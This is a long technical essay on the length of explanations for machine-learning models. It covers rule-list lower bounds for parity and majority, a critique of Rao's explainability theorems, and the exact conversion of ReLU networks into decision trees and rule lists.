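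The hardest function to describe exactly can be easier to approximate because the two tasks are difficult for different reasons. An exact rule can't cover any wrong inputs, and in parity, any rule that covers two or more inputs covers some wrong ones. Once we allow errors, the difficulty depends on whether the rules' mistakes can overlap. Each of the 1,024 rules above is wrong on half of the inputs it covers, but every wrongly covered input is covered twice and every correctly covered one only once. Together, the rules therefore cover all 524,288 odd inputs and only 262,144 even ones. This overlap is possible because of parity's regularity, which a random function lacks.

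### What ordering the rules changes

A short rule set always gives a short ordered list, but the reverse isn't true, so the exact counts above don't apply to lists.

Parity itself has an ordered rule list that is shorter than an unordered set. Suppose six features are split into two blocks of three, so that each block can have an even number of yeses in four ways. The first 16 rules fix both blocks to even settings and answer "no". The next eight rules each fix one block to an even setting, ignore the other block, and answer "yes". They are correct because the other block must be odd, or an earlier rule would have applied. The default answers "no". This list has 25 rules including the default, while an unordered set with its default has 33.

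Twenty features can be split into six blocks of three and one block of two. The ordered list has one rule for each way of fixing some blocks to even settings and ignoring the rest, starting with the rules that fix the most blocks. A block of three has five options and a block of two has three, so the list has $5^6 \times 3 = 46{,}875$ rules, including the default. The unordered set has 524,289.

The length still grows exponentially. A decision tree for parity must have $2^n$ leaves. Rossman (2020) shows in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* that any function with an ordered list of $m$ rules has a tree with at most about $2^{n - cn/\log m}$ leaves, for some constant $c$. Both can hold only if $\log m$ grows in proportion to $n$, so parity needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ ordered rules. For majority, the same inequality gives a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$. Neither bound has a usable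 constant, so we can't use them to calculate how far below 46,875 the shortest list for 20 features might be.

For some functions, an ordered list needs far fewer rules than an unordered one. Krause (2006), in *On the Computational Power of Boolean Decision Lists*, considers a function that compares two numbers, with their binary digits as the features. The answer is "yes" if the first number is at least as large as the second. An ordered list can compare the digits from left to right. At the first position where they differ, it answers "yes" if the first number has the 1 and "no" if the second does. Two 20-digit binary numbers take 41 rules, two for each digit plus the default.

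An unordered rule set for the same comparison needs at least $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, rules. The correct answer is "yes" whenever the two numbers are equal. A rule that covered both (5, 5) and (9, 9) would also cover (5, 9), where the answer is "no", because each of its conditions concerns a digit of only one number. Each of the $2^{20}$ pairs of equal numbers therefore needs its own rule. Writing the rules for "no" instead of "yes" doesn't help with this function.

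For other functions, the number of rules can depend heavily on which class they describe. Suppose a bank groups 20 checks into ten pairs and refuses anyone who fails both checks in any pair. Ten rules describe the refusals, but the approvals need 1,024, one for each way of choosing one passed check from every pair. *On converting CNF to DNF* (Miltersen, 2003) studies how large this gap can get. An ordered list avoids the problem because it can put the ten refusal rules first and approve everyone else by default.

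Ordering the rules does little to reduce the number needed for a random function. Each ordered rule also specifies a class, so there are $2 \cdot 3^n$ possible rules instead of $3^n$, which barely changes the counting argument. Almost every function of 20 features still needs more than 6,000 ordered rules at 25% error. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (Lovett, Wu and Zhang, 2019) shows that some functions of $w$ features need on the order of $2^w/w$ ordered rules even if a third of the answers may be wrong.

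Their main result concerns lists in which no rule has more than $w$ conditions. For any fixed error, one can delete all but $2^{O(w)}$ of the rules, however many rules and features there were at the start. The rules kept are those that random inputs trigger most often. Rules with many conditions are even easier to delete because they rarely apply. A rule with 27 conditions applies to fewer than one input in 100 million, so removing every rule with 27 or more conditions from a list of a million rules changes less than 1% of the answers. These results assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely.

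### Finding the shortest rule set

The proofs above work because parity and majority are so symmetrical. For an arbitrary function, no known method finds the smallest rule set quickly in every case. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a simple proof that deciding whether $k$ rules are enough is NP-complete. Masek had proved this in the 1970s but never published it. The result holds even when the computer receives the complete table of answers and its running time is measured against the table's length, so the length of the table alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

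In practice people often use a greedy method. It lists every correct rule from which no condition can be removed, then repeatedly chooses the rule that covers the most remaining "yes" inputs until none are left. The result is at most on the order of $\log N$ times longer than the shortest rule set, where $N = 2^n$ is the number of rows in the table, so the factor can grow in proportion to the number of features. Allender and colleagues construct functions for which the greedy method does this badly. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a factor better than $(\log N)^\gamma$, for some constant $\gamma > 0$.

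A rule count produced by a program, such as those researchers report for trained networks, is therefore usually only an upper limit. Showing that no shorter rule set exists takes a separate argument or an exhaustive search.

### Conditions that count

If a rule's condition can count features, majority takes one rule. The bank with 21 checks could use "approve if at least 11 checks pass". Parity also becomes short. With 20 features, an ordered list of 21 rules is enough: answer "no" if at least 20 are "yes", then "yes" if at least 19 are, then "no" if at least 18 are, and so on down to a default.

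In *Alternation Depth of Threshold Decision Lists*, Podolskii and Prior study ordered lists with slanted conditions, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Lists with ordinary conditions are a special case. They describe the existing methods for proving that such lists must be long as quite limited. Still, *Lower Bounds for Linear Decision Lists* (2019) proves that $2^{\Omega(n)}$ of these more powerful rules are needed for a simple function that groups the features into pairs and answers "yes" if the two members disagree in more than half of the pairs.

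Majority can also be described in one line, "more than half are yes," for any number of features, but its exact rule set grows from 10 rules at five features to 352,716 at 21. Description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function, doesn't depend on rules, so it can be small even when the rule count is large.

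## Whether any other form of explanation could be shorter

Majority over 21 features takes 352,716 exact rules, with nearly 3.9 million conditions. In Python, the same function is `lambda x:2*sum(x)>len(x)`, which counts the yeses and checks whether they make up more than half. This code is 24 characters long, or 192 bits, and works for any number of features. A Python function for parity takes 17 characters.

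Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. The choice of programming language matters little, because we can move a program to another language by attaching an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on $f$. No general method can compute $K(f)$, and any program we write for $f$ gives only an upper limit.

Rule lists, trees and formulas can all be written as programs, so a model with no short program has no short explanation in any of these forms. A model can have a short program and still have no short explanation in these forms, and the majority function is an example.

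### Trading length against error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. An explanation is any function $g$ that approximates the model $f$, and its length is $K(g)$. Rao defines two quantities:

- $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the smallest error that an explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve.
- $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the length of the shortest explanation with error at most $\delta$.

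$\varepsilon_f$ and $\kappa_f$ describe the same curve, because $\varepsilon_f(k) \le \delta$ exactly when $k \ge \kappa_f(\delta)$. The error can be an average over inputs or the largest error on any input.

Rao proves that $\kappa_f(0) = K(f)$, so the shortest explanation with zero error is as long as the shortest program for the model. This holds because a program that agrees with the model on every input is itself a program for the model. Any shorter explanation must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

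An explanation that is too short to be exact may still differ from the model on very few inputs. Suppose a model outputs the majority value of 100 yes/no features, except at a million inputs chosen at random, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes over 80 million bits. A 192-bit program that computes the majority leaves out these exceptions and is wrong on about one input in $10^{24}$.

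The curve can also have the opposite shape. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no features, ignores a random selection of them and answers with the parity of the rest. An exact program needs 1,000 bits to record which features count, plus a few hundred bits of code. Any one explanation can match at least 51% of the answers for at most 2,500 of the $2^{1000}$ possible selections, and there are fewer than $2^{961}$ programs of 960 bits or fewer. For all but about one selection in 200 million, every explanation of 960 bits or fewer is therefore wrong on more than 49% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing, while a few hundred more bits bring the error to zero.

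Rao also has a theorem that, for smooth models, each extra bit beyond some length reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. Rao uses this to support choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the error is zero at every length from $K(f)$ up, so the theorem is trivially true there, and it doesn't rule out sudden drops at shorter lengths.

### Weights are not the shortest description

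Rao's exact result compares an explanation with the model's shortest description, which may be far shorter than the file that stores the model. For example, a network with a billion weights that computes majority would have a description length of at most 192 bits.

Informal arguments often miss the difference between how many parameters a model has and how hard its behavior is to describe. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explanations as lossy compression and argues that they must lose more detail as models gain parameters. This follows only if the additional parameters make the model's behavior harder to describe. Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could perform equally well if trained alone. If so, many of the weights may add little to the description.

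Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, compare the size of models with what people can read. A billion weights in a standard 16-bit format take up 16 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. The weights and code of a public model explain its behavior completely, but they are too long for anyone to read. A shorter exact explanation might still exist.

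The weights and the code that runs them form a program for the model, so their combined length is an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. No one knows how far below this limit the shortest description of a real network lies.

### Functions with no pattern

If a function's answer to each input is chosen by tossing a coin, its exact rule list and any other exact explanation will almost always be long. With $n$ yes/no features, almost every such function has a description length close to $2^n$ bits, the size of its full table of answers.

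Rao makes the stronger claim that, for almost every function, even an approximate explanation of up to about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation can store the answers for 60% of the inputs and give the more common of the remaining answers for all the others. It is then wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. With 20 features this takes about 629,000 bits, but Rao's theorem implies that an error below 25% should take more than a million.

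The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly shows that a fixed explanation has a probability of at most $e^{-2^n/8}$, or about $2^{-0.18 \cdot 2^n}$, of matching a random function on three quarters of inputs. The last step multiplies this bound by the number of explanations, which is less than $2^{k+1}$. If $k$ is close to $2^n$, the product is far above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability. The argument works only while $k$ is below about $0.18 \cdot 2^n$.

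A more careful version uses the counting argument from the previous section, with programs in place of rule sets. With $H(e)$ as defined there, almost every function needs at least about

$$(1 - H(e))\,2^n \text{ bits}$$

for an explanation with error $e$. Standard results on lossy compression show that an explanation can come close to this limit when $n$ is large. For 20 features, leaving out the few hundred bits of code, the numbers are:

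| Error allowed | Bits if we store part of the table | Minimum bits for almost every function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1% | 1,028,000 | 964,000 |
| 10% | 839,000 | 557,000 |
| 20% | 629,000 | 292,000 |
| 25% | 524,000 | 198,000 |

So Rao is right that random functions resist explanation, but allowing errors helps much more than the theorem implies.

Trained networks are not random functions in this sense. With 100 yes/no features, the table of answers has about $10^{30}$ entries, but a network with a billion 16-bit weights can be described in roughly 16 billion bits at most. Complex systems may behave like random functions in certain regions, as Rao suggests, but if such a region is easy to describe, it can't contain many more than 16 billion inputs, because the weights determine all the answers.

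### Smooth scores

Many classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose there are $d$ features between 0 and 1, and the score is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Rao asks how long an explanation must be to stay within $\delta$ of the score everywhere.

Rao's upper bound is correct. One can divide the space into a grid of small cubes, store the score at the center of each, and use that score for the whole cube. When the number of features $d$ is fixed, this takes on the order of $(L/\delta)^d \log(L/\delta)$ bits. The number of bits grows exponentially with $d$.

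Rao then claims that for every $L$-Lipschitz score, any explanation of $k$ bits has a largest error of at least order $L \cdot 2^{-k/d}$. This is false when the score is constant, because if the model outputs 0.5 for everyone, "output 0.5" is a short explanation with no error.

Even if the formula were true, it wouldn't show what Rao takes it to show, which is that the exponential growth is unavoidable. Solving it for length gives

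$$k \gtrsim d \log_2(L/\delta),$$

which grows only in proportion to the number of features. With ten features and $L/\delta = 100$, this is about 66 bits, ignoring constants.

Two steps in the proof fail. Rao assumes that a $k$-bit program can divide the space into at most $2^{k+1}$ constant pieces, but that is the number of different programs. A single short program, "output $x$", has infinitely many output values. Rao also treats $L$ times the distance as a lower bound on how much the score varies, when it is an upper bound.

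A correct limit on how short explanations can be comes from counting functions that differ enough to need separate explanations. The method goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) describes their ε-entropy as the minimum number of bits needed to represent a member of a set with accuracy ε.

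We can divide the space into $m^d$ equal cubes, start with a score of 0.5 everywhere, and add a pyramid in each cube that points either up or down. Each pyramid can have a height of $L/(2m)$, the most the score can change between a cube's wall and its center without exceeding the rate $L$. Two scores whose pyramids point in opposite directions in some cube then differ by $L/m$ at that cube's center. If this is more than $2\delta$, no explanation can be within $\delta$ of both.

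There are $2^{m^d}$ ways to choose the directions, and each needs its own explanation. Some score therefore needs at least

$$m^d \text{ bits}, \quad \text{for any whole number } m < \frac{L}{2\delta}.$$

With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, we can use $m = 49$. That gives 2,401 bits for two features and about $8 \times 10^{16}$ for ten, so in the worst case the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of features. Describing only the classes can take just as many bits, because with a threshold of 0.5, the class at each cube's center depends on which way its pyramid points.

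But this limit applies only to the hardest scores. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (Lanthaler, 2024) explains the difference between a limit for a class of functions and a limit for a single function. An encoding that works for any member of a large class needs enough bits to tell the members apart. If the class contains only one known function, a decoder can always output that function, so counting the members gives no useful limit. Rao's theorem fails because it applies a worst-case limit to every function individually.

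Lanthaler also proves a general version for $L = 1$, in which the number of bits needed for the whole class is at least the number of balls of radius $6\delta$ needed to cover the set of possible inputs. The bound therefore depends on how much room the inputs occupy, which may be much less than the number of features suggests. Rao gives a matching upper limit for average error. If data with 1,000 features lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent for a smooth score is 10 rather than 1,000.

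### Short local explanations and how many it takes

According to another of Rao's theorems, local explanations avoid the exponential growth. Rao claims that, within distance $r$ of a chosen input, an explanation accurate to within $\delta$ needs only on the order of $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits.

This is plausible when $r$ is at most $\delta/L$. The score can't change by more than $\delta$ over that distance, so one constant is enough, and it takes few bits to store. For larger neighborhoods, Rao divides the ball into smaller ones and describes a program that finds the small ball containing the input and returns "the appropriate constant approximation". The program must include each constant or a rule for computing it. In general, there are on the order of $(Lr/\delta)^d$ constants to store.

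The theorem also contradicts the pyramid count. If the neighborhood contains the whole space, the local explanation is global. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and ten features, the logarithm is then about 8, but some scores need $8 \times 10^{16}$ bits. The gap grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

Covering the whole space with neighborhoods small enough for one constant each takes on the order of $(L/\delta)^d$ neighborhoods. In the same example, comparing volumes gives a lower bound of 3,183 neighborhoods for two features and $3.9 \times 10^{19}$ for ten. Each local explanation is short, but a complete set of them is as long as the global explanation it was meant to replace. Researchers who pool local rules may need fewer if a rule extends well beyond its starting point or if the inputs occupy only part of the space.

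### The same conditions in other combinations

Description length allows any program, including ones no reader could follow. A stricter approach fixes a set of conditions that readers understand and allows any way of combining them. The three cases from Bressan and colleagues show how much this freedom helps: no close approximation exists, close approximations exist but there is no general limit on their depth, or a single depth is enough for every accuracy.

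The paper gives a very small example of each case. In the first, there are two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the model answers "yes" only for $a$. The only condition is true of both inputs, so no combination built from it can separate them. If the two inputs are equally likely, every explanation is wrong half the time.

For the second, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 up, and let the model output "yes" for everything except 0. The allowed conditions are "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, but not "is it 0?". Suppose 0 comes up half the time, and the numbers from 1 to 1,000 share the other half equally. A tree has to give 0 the same output as every number it doesn't test for, so to get the error down to 10%, it must test for about 800 numbers. If the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 share that half instead, it must test for about 800,000. Yet the model can be described in full as "the input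 is greater than 0".

The third case occurs if the model outputs "yes" only for 0 and the conditions are "is it between 1 and $n$?" for every $n$. One test is enough for any accuracy below 100%, because we can choose an $n$ so large that bigger numbers almost never occur. If 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has 1/4, 2 has 1/8 and so on, a test with $n = 10$ is wrong about 0.05% of the time. But no finite tree is exact, because it can't distinguish 0 from numbers larger than every $n$ in its tests.

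Surprisingly, no model falls between the second and third cases, so none needs trees that slowly get deeper as the allowed error shrinks. Bressan and colleagues prove this by asking whether trees of some fixed depth can do slightly better than guessing under every distribution.

If they can, then for any finite sample, a theorem from game theory guarantees a weighted mixture of these trees in which a clear majority is right on every input. As long as the family of conditions isn't too flexible, a fixed number of trees drawn from the mixture can replace the whole mixture. Their majority vote is also a tree, with depth at most the number of trees times the depth of each. This depth doesn't depend on the accuracy or the distribution, so the model belongs to the third case.

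If for every depth there is some distribution on which that depth is not enough, Bressan and colleagues mix a sequence of these distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any proposed formula that gives depth in terms of accuracy, they can choose the sequence so that the formula fails on the mixture.

The result extends from tree depth to many other measures of size, including the size of a circuit, which can reuse intermediate results. Testing the conditions one after another turns any circuit built from $s$ conditions into a tree of depth at most $s$. Switching from trees to circuits may therefore make an explanation much shorter, but if tree depth must grow without limit, so must circuit size. Keeping the size fixed requires different conditions, such as "is it 0?" in the example above.

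### What regulators can require

Rao applies the theory to law. The main claim is that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible explanation error. In the proof, people can follow explanations of at most $k_{\text{human}}$ bits, and a sufficiently capable model has a longer description than that, so any explanation people can follow must be wrong somewhere.

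Rao doesn't show that an explanation that is wrong somewhere has more than a negligible error. Rao claims that the error becomes significant as the gap between $K(f)$ and $k_{\text{human}}$ grows, but the theorem cited for this only gives the smallest distance between two different outputs, which doesn't depend on the gap. The majority model with exceptions is a counterexample if error means the share of inputs that the explanation gets wrong. Raising the number of random exceptions from a million to a billion makes the exact description hundreds of times longer, but the 192-bit explanation is still wrong on only about one input in $10^{21}$.

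The claim is partly right, because if a model has no description short enough for people to follow, no explanation they can follow is exact. And if a regulation requires an explanation of at most $k$ bits with an error of at most $\delta$, nobody can comply for a model with $\kappa_f(\delta) > k$. But regulators usually can't tell whether a model's $\kappa_f(\delta)$ exceeds $k$, because there is no general way to compute it. They can show that a requirement is achievable by producing an explanation that meets it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the requirement is impossible to meet.

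Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may contain a contradiction, since it requires enough transparency to "interpret the system's output" while high-risk systems must remain accurate. But a person can interpret an output without an exact account of the whole model, so this requirement doesn't conflict with the part of the theorem that still holds.

Suzuki and Wang reach a similar conclusion about governance by another route. They prove that, on average and apart from small terms,

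$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + \text{length of an exact explanation} \;\ge\; C(y \mid x).$$

Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the AI gives the right output $y$ for input $x$, and $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. A good AI makes the first term small, so if the right outputs are complex, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

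For a classifier with two classes, this inequality gives no useful lower bound on the length of an explanation. A tiny program can print "yes" or "no", so the right-hand side is never more than a small constant. The theorem is more relevant to systems that generate text or images, but even there a program can simply contain the output, so the bound can't be much larger than the output itself. For a chatbot whose answers are about a page long, it can't be much more than a page. The inequality also covers only exact explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave inexact ones to future work.

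Rao's practical proposal doesn't depend on the disputed theorems. For each purpose, a regulator would state which inputs matter, what kind of explanation is acceptable, how long it may be and how much error is tolerable. For the bank's retrained loan model, the requirement could be a rule list with at most six conditions and at least 99% fidelity over all possible inputs. The first three exceptions and the default meet it, with six conditions and 99.8% fidelity.

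## Converting trained networks into exactly equivalent rules

The fictional loan model was easy to write as a rule list because it began as one, whereas a trained neural network begins as a collection of weights. A mechanical procedure can turn the weights of a ReLU network, the most common type, into rules that give the same answer as the network on every input. Researchers have done this for small networks, so we can count the rules for those networks instead of only proving bounds on their number.

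### From neurons to a tree

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each neuron in the hidden layers, those between the inputs and the output, computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if it is 0. The last layer computes a weighted sum called the score, and a network with two classes outputs "yes" when the score is above 0.

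Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons each:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, y), \quad h_3 = \max(0, -y)$$

$$k_1 = \max(0,\, h_2 - h_1 - h_3), \quad k_2 = \max(0, h_2), \quad k_3 = \max(0, h_3)$$

$$\text{score} = k_1 - k_2 + k_3$$

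The input $x = 1$, $y = 3$ turns on $h_1$, $h_2$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ and leaves the other two off. For any input that produces this same pattern, we can drop the "max" from the neurons that are on and replace the others with 0. Then $k_1$ equals $y - x$ and $k_2$ equals $y$, so the score is $(y - x) - y = -x$. The pattern occurs exactly when $x > 0$ and $y > x$. This gives the rule that if $x > 0$ and $y > x$, the score is $-x$.

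The same thing works for any ReLU network. Once we know which neurons are on, a network with two hidden layers computes

$$\text{score} = W_2 A_2 W_1 A_1 W_0\, x,$$

where the $W$ matrices hold the weights and each $A$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. (An extra input that always equals 1 takes care of the constants.) The product is a single row of numbers, so the score is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs.

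To build a tree, we ask whether each neuron is on, one at a time, starting with the first layer. Each question is a slanted condition on the inputs, because the earlier answers have reduced everything before that neuron to a weighted sum. The last question is whether the score is above 0. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) applies this method to networks that control simulated machines. There, $n$ neurons give a tree of depth $n$, with one on/off pattern per path. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and notes that the challenge is to find and store all the regions.

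Other kinds of network need more questions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the conversion to image networks, where a step that keeps the largest of four neighboring values adds six comparisons. It also covers recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Each neuron needs a question at every step, so ten neurons reading 100 steps give a tree 1,000 levels deep. If the neurons use a smooth curve instead of ReLU, the conversion is no longer exact, because straight pieces can only approximate the curve.

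### Pieces and decision regions

A network with six neurons has 64 possible on/off patterns, but most never occur. In the example, $h_2$ and $h_3$ can't both be on, because $y$ can't be both positive and negative. Only seven patterns occur, two of them only on the line $y = 0$, and several share a formula.

| What we count in the six-neuron example | Number |
|---|---|
| Combinations of on and off | 64 |
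| Patterns that some input produces | 7 |
| Patterns that fill an area | 5 |
| Convex pieces with one formula each | 4 |
| Connected pieces with one formula each | 3 |
| Decision regions | 2 |

Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, which give counts from 3 to 7 for this network. None of these definitions counts decision regions. The score is above 0 exactly when $y$ is below 0, so the exact rule list is "if $y$ is below 0, yes; otherwise, no".

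A network can therefore have many pieces and a very short rule list. A network with the score $x + y - 1$ has only one piece, but no finite list matches it exactly if each condition may use only one feature. If we allow slanted conditions, a network needs at most one rule per pattern, because the "yes" inputs within a pattern lie on one side of a flat boundary.

Some networks need nearly all of their pieces, such as Telgarsky's 60-node network, where the class changes once in each piece. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that a specially designed network with $M$ neurons can represent an oblique decision tree with $2^M$ leaves.

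Pascanu et al. and Montúfar et al. published the first bounds on the number of pieces in 2014, based on a network's size and depth. Later work, including a 2019 paper by Hanin and Rolnick, studied the average number. Stargalla et al. prove that counting the pieces of a particular network exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the number to within an exponential factor either.

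Measured rule counts come from small networks. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, trained networks with two hidden layers of five neurons on 20 problems. They converted each network into a tree and deleted the paths whose conditions contradicted each other. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations of on and off, but the average number of rules ranged from about 10 for a thyroid dataset to 282 for a simulated sheepdog, and was below 50 on 16 of the 20 problems. These counts may leave out some rarely visited pieces of the input space, because Nguyen and colleagues also pruned the trees and measured their reported 100% fidelity on test cases or random samples.

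Even these counts can be much larger than a nearly exact description needs. On the Occupancy dataset, the exact trees had 13.5 rules on average, while ordinary trees with two or three leaves agreed with the network on 99.95% of test cases.

The exact rules for the sheepdog network are much longer than the network itself. The network has four inputs, ten hidden neurons and four outputs, with 79 weights and constants. The exact list has 282 rules, each with nine slanted conditions, and each condition contains four weights and a threshold, for a total of about 12,700 numbers. The network is 160 times shorter, so this model has a short description even though its rule list is long.

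Monke and colleagues make it possible to convert larger networks by building only the branches that training cases use. Extrapolating from their measurements, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes, compared with about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years for the program by Nguyen and colleagues. The tree has at most one leaf per training case, but it is guaranteed to match the network only on inputs that produce the same on/off pattern as some training case. The program can add a branch when an input produces a new pattern.

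### Exact lists without slanted conditions

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts networks into rules with conditions like "color is red", which are much easier to read than weighted sums. It divides numeric features such as age into three ranges before training, so an exact list of rules always exists.

Their example is a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or unripe from its color (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). One hidden neuron adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for any other size, and subtracts 5. It turns on only for red tomatoes that are medium or big. The other hidden neuron has different weights but turns on for the same tomatoes. The network's score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs minus 1, which is 1 for those tomatoes and −1 for all others. The exactly equivalent rule list is "if red and medium, ripe; if red and big, ripe; otherwise,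 unripe". If "not small" were an allowed condition, one rule and a default would be enough.

For larger networks, the method works through the layers and keeps a list for each neuron. Each entry contains a rule and the formula that applies to the neuron when the rule holds. The method builds the next layer's lists by combining these entries and splitting them wherever a neuron can be either on or off.

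Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons on the Adult income data and three other datasets: Contraception (which women use it), Nursery (which children get a place) and Cars (which cars are acceptable). The exact lists contain rules for the "yes" class, and everything else is "no" by default. They also made shortened lists by keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training case.

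| | Adult | Contraception | Nursery | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 108,864 | 18,432 | 12,960 | 1,728 |
| Different "yes" cases in the training data | 1,793 | 344 | 6,663 | 414 |
| Rules in the exact list | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
| Rules in the shortened list | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |
| Fidelity of the shortened list | 99.2% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Fidelity on the network's errors | 98.2% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

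On Adult, the exact list is seven times as long as a list of every "yes" case in the training data. But the exact list covers all 108,864 possible inputs, while the list of memorized cases would be useless for a new applicant. About 96% of the exact list's rules apply only to combinations of features that never appear in the training data, and leaving them out changes fewer than 1% of the list's answers on the test data.

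The length of the rule list depends largely on what kind of condition the rules can use. Nine hidden neurons have at most 512 on/off patterns, so 512 rules would always be enough for the "yes" class if their conditions could be slanted, meaning that each could combine several features. With conditions that each name one value of one feature, the same network took 12,802 rules.

These counts aren't minimal, because the method requires every rule to use the features in a fixed order. A rule can include the third feature only if it also includes the first two. If a network's answer depended only on the last of Adult's nine features, one short rule would describe it, but the method would produce 54,432 rules, one for every combination of values of the other eight. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order splits rules, but use it because it makes rules quick to combine. Two rules in the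 same order are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so the program can merge two sorted lists in a single pass instead of trying every pair.

The last row of the table matters to anyone who uses rules to find a network's mistakes. On Nursery, the shortened list drops only 38 of 280 rules and still agrees with the network on 98.5% of test cases, but it agrees on only 53.1% of the test cases that the network got wrong. A surrogate tree trained on the network's answers agreed on 87.5% of those cases.

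A shortened list can disagree with the network only by answering "no" where the network answers "yes". So when they disagree on one of the network's errors, the network has wrongly accepted a case under a rule that no training case had used. It makes sense that mistakes collect there, because the network had no examples to learn from. However, the samples are small. The percentages for Cars are consistent with 13 errors, seven of which the shortened list reproduced, and those for Nursery are consistent with 32 errors.

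On Contraception, the shortened list was slightly more accurate than the network (65.4% versus 64.7%), which could make it a better classifier but does not make it a better explanation of the network.

### Control networks

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks that choose actions in two standard simulations. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the network receives the car's position and speed. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed.

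Their program avoids creating branches that no input can reach. Before it splits on a neuron, it checks whether the inputs that reach that point in the tree can turn the neuron both on and off, and it splits only if they can. This check is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. In the six-neuron example above, once a path has established that $y$ is positive, the program does not split on $h_3$, $k_2$ or $k_3$. When no neuron is left to split on, the program compares the scores of the actions and splits further if more than one action can have the highest score.

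Geometry limits how large the tree can get. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer draws a line across the plane, and $m$ lines cut a plane into at most $1 + m + m(m-1)/2$ regions. With $d$ inputs, the limit is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{m}{j}.$$

Each further layer can divide every existing region into at most this many parts, with $m$ taken from that layer. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a bound on the number of on/off patterns.

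| Two hidden layers of | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons each | 1,369 | 26,569 | 65,536 |
| 32 neurons each | 279,841 | 1.7 billion | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |

Comparing the actions' scores can split these further, by a factor that depends on the number of actions. Chang and colleagues describe the growth as polynomial in layer width, which is true if the number of inputs and layers stays fixed. But the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. In a network with two wide hidden layers, doubling the width of both multiplies the bound by about 16 with two inputs and by about 256 with four. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons in each layer, as in many image networks, the bound allows every combination.

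The measured trees followed the same pattern. They grew faster for CartPole than for MountainCar, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the number of inputs. Removing unreachable branches shrank the tree by a larger share for networks with more layers. Every conversion took less than a minute.

Chang and colleagues built the trees so that a program could verify them. For MountainCar, the program had to prove that the car reaches the top within a certain number of steps from every starting position in a small range. One method encodes all the steps in a single formula, with a copy of the network or tree for each step. Even for a network with one hidden neuron, checking more than 38 steps this way took over 60,000 seconds. With the equivalent tree, which has three leaves, the program could check up to 64 steps. For CartPole, the method failed beyond 10 steps with both networks and trees.

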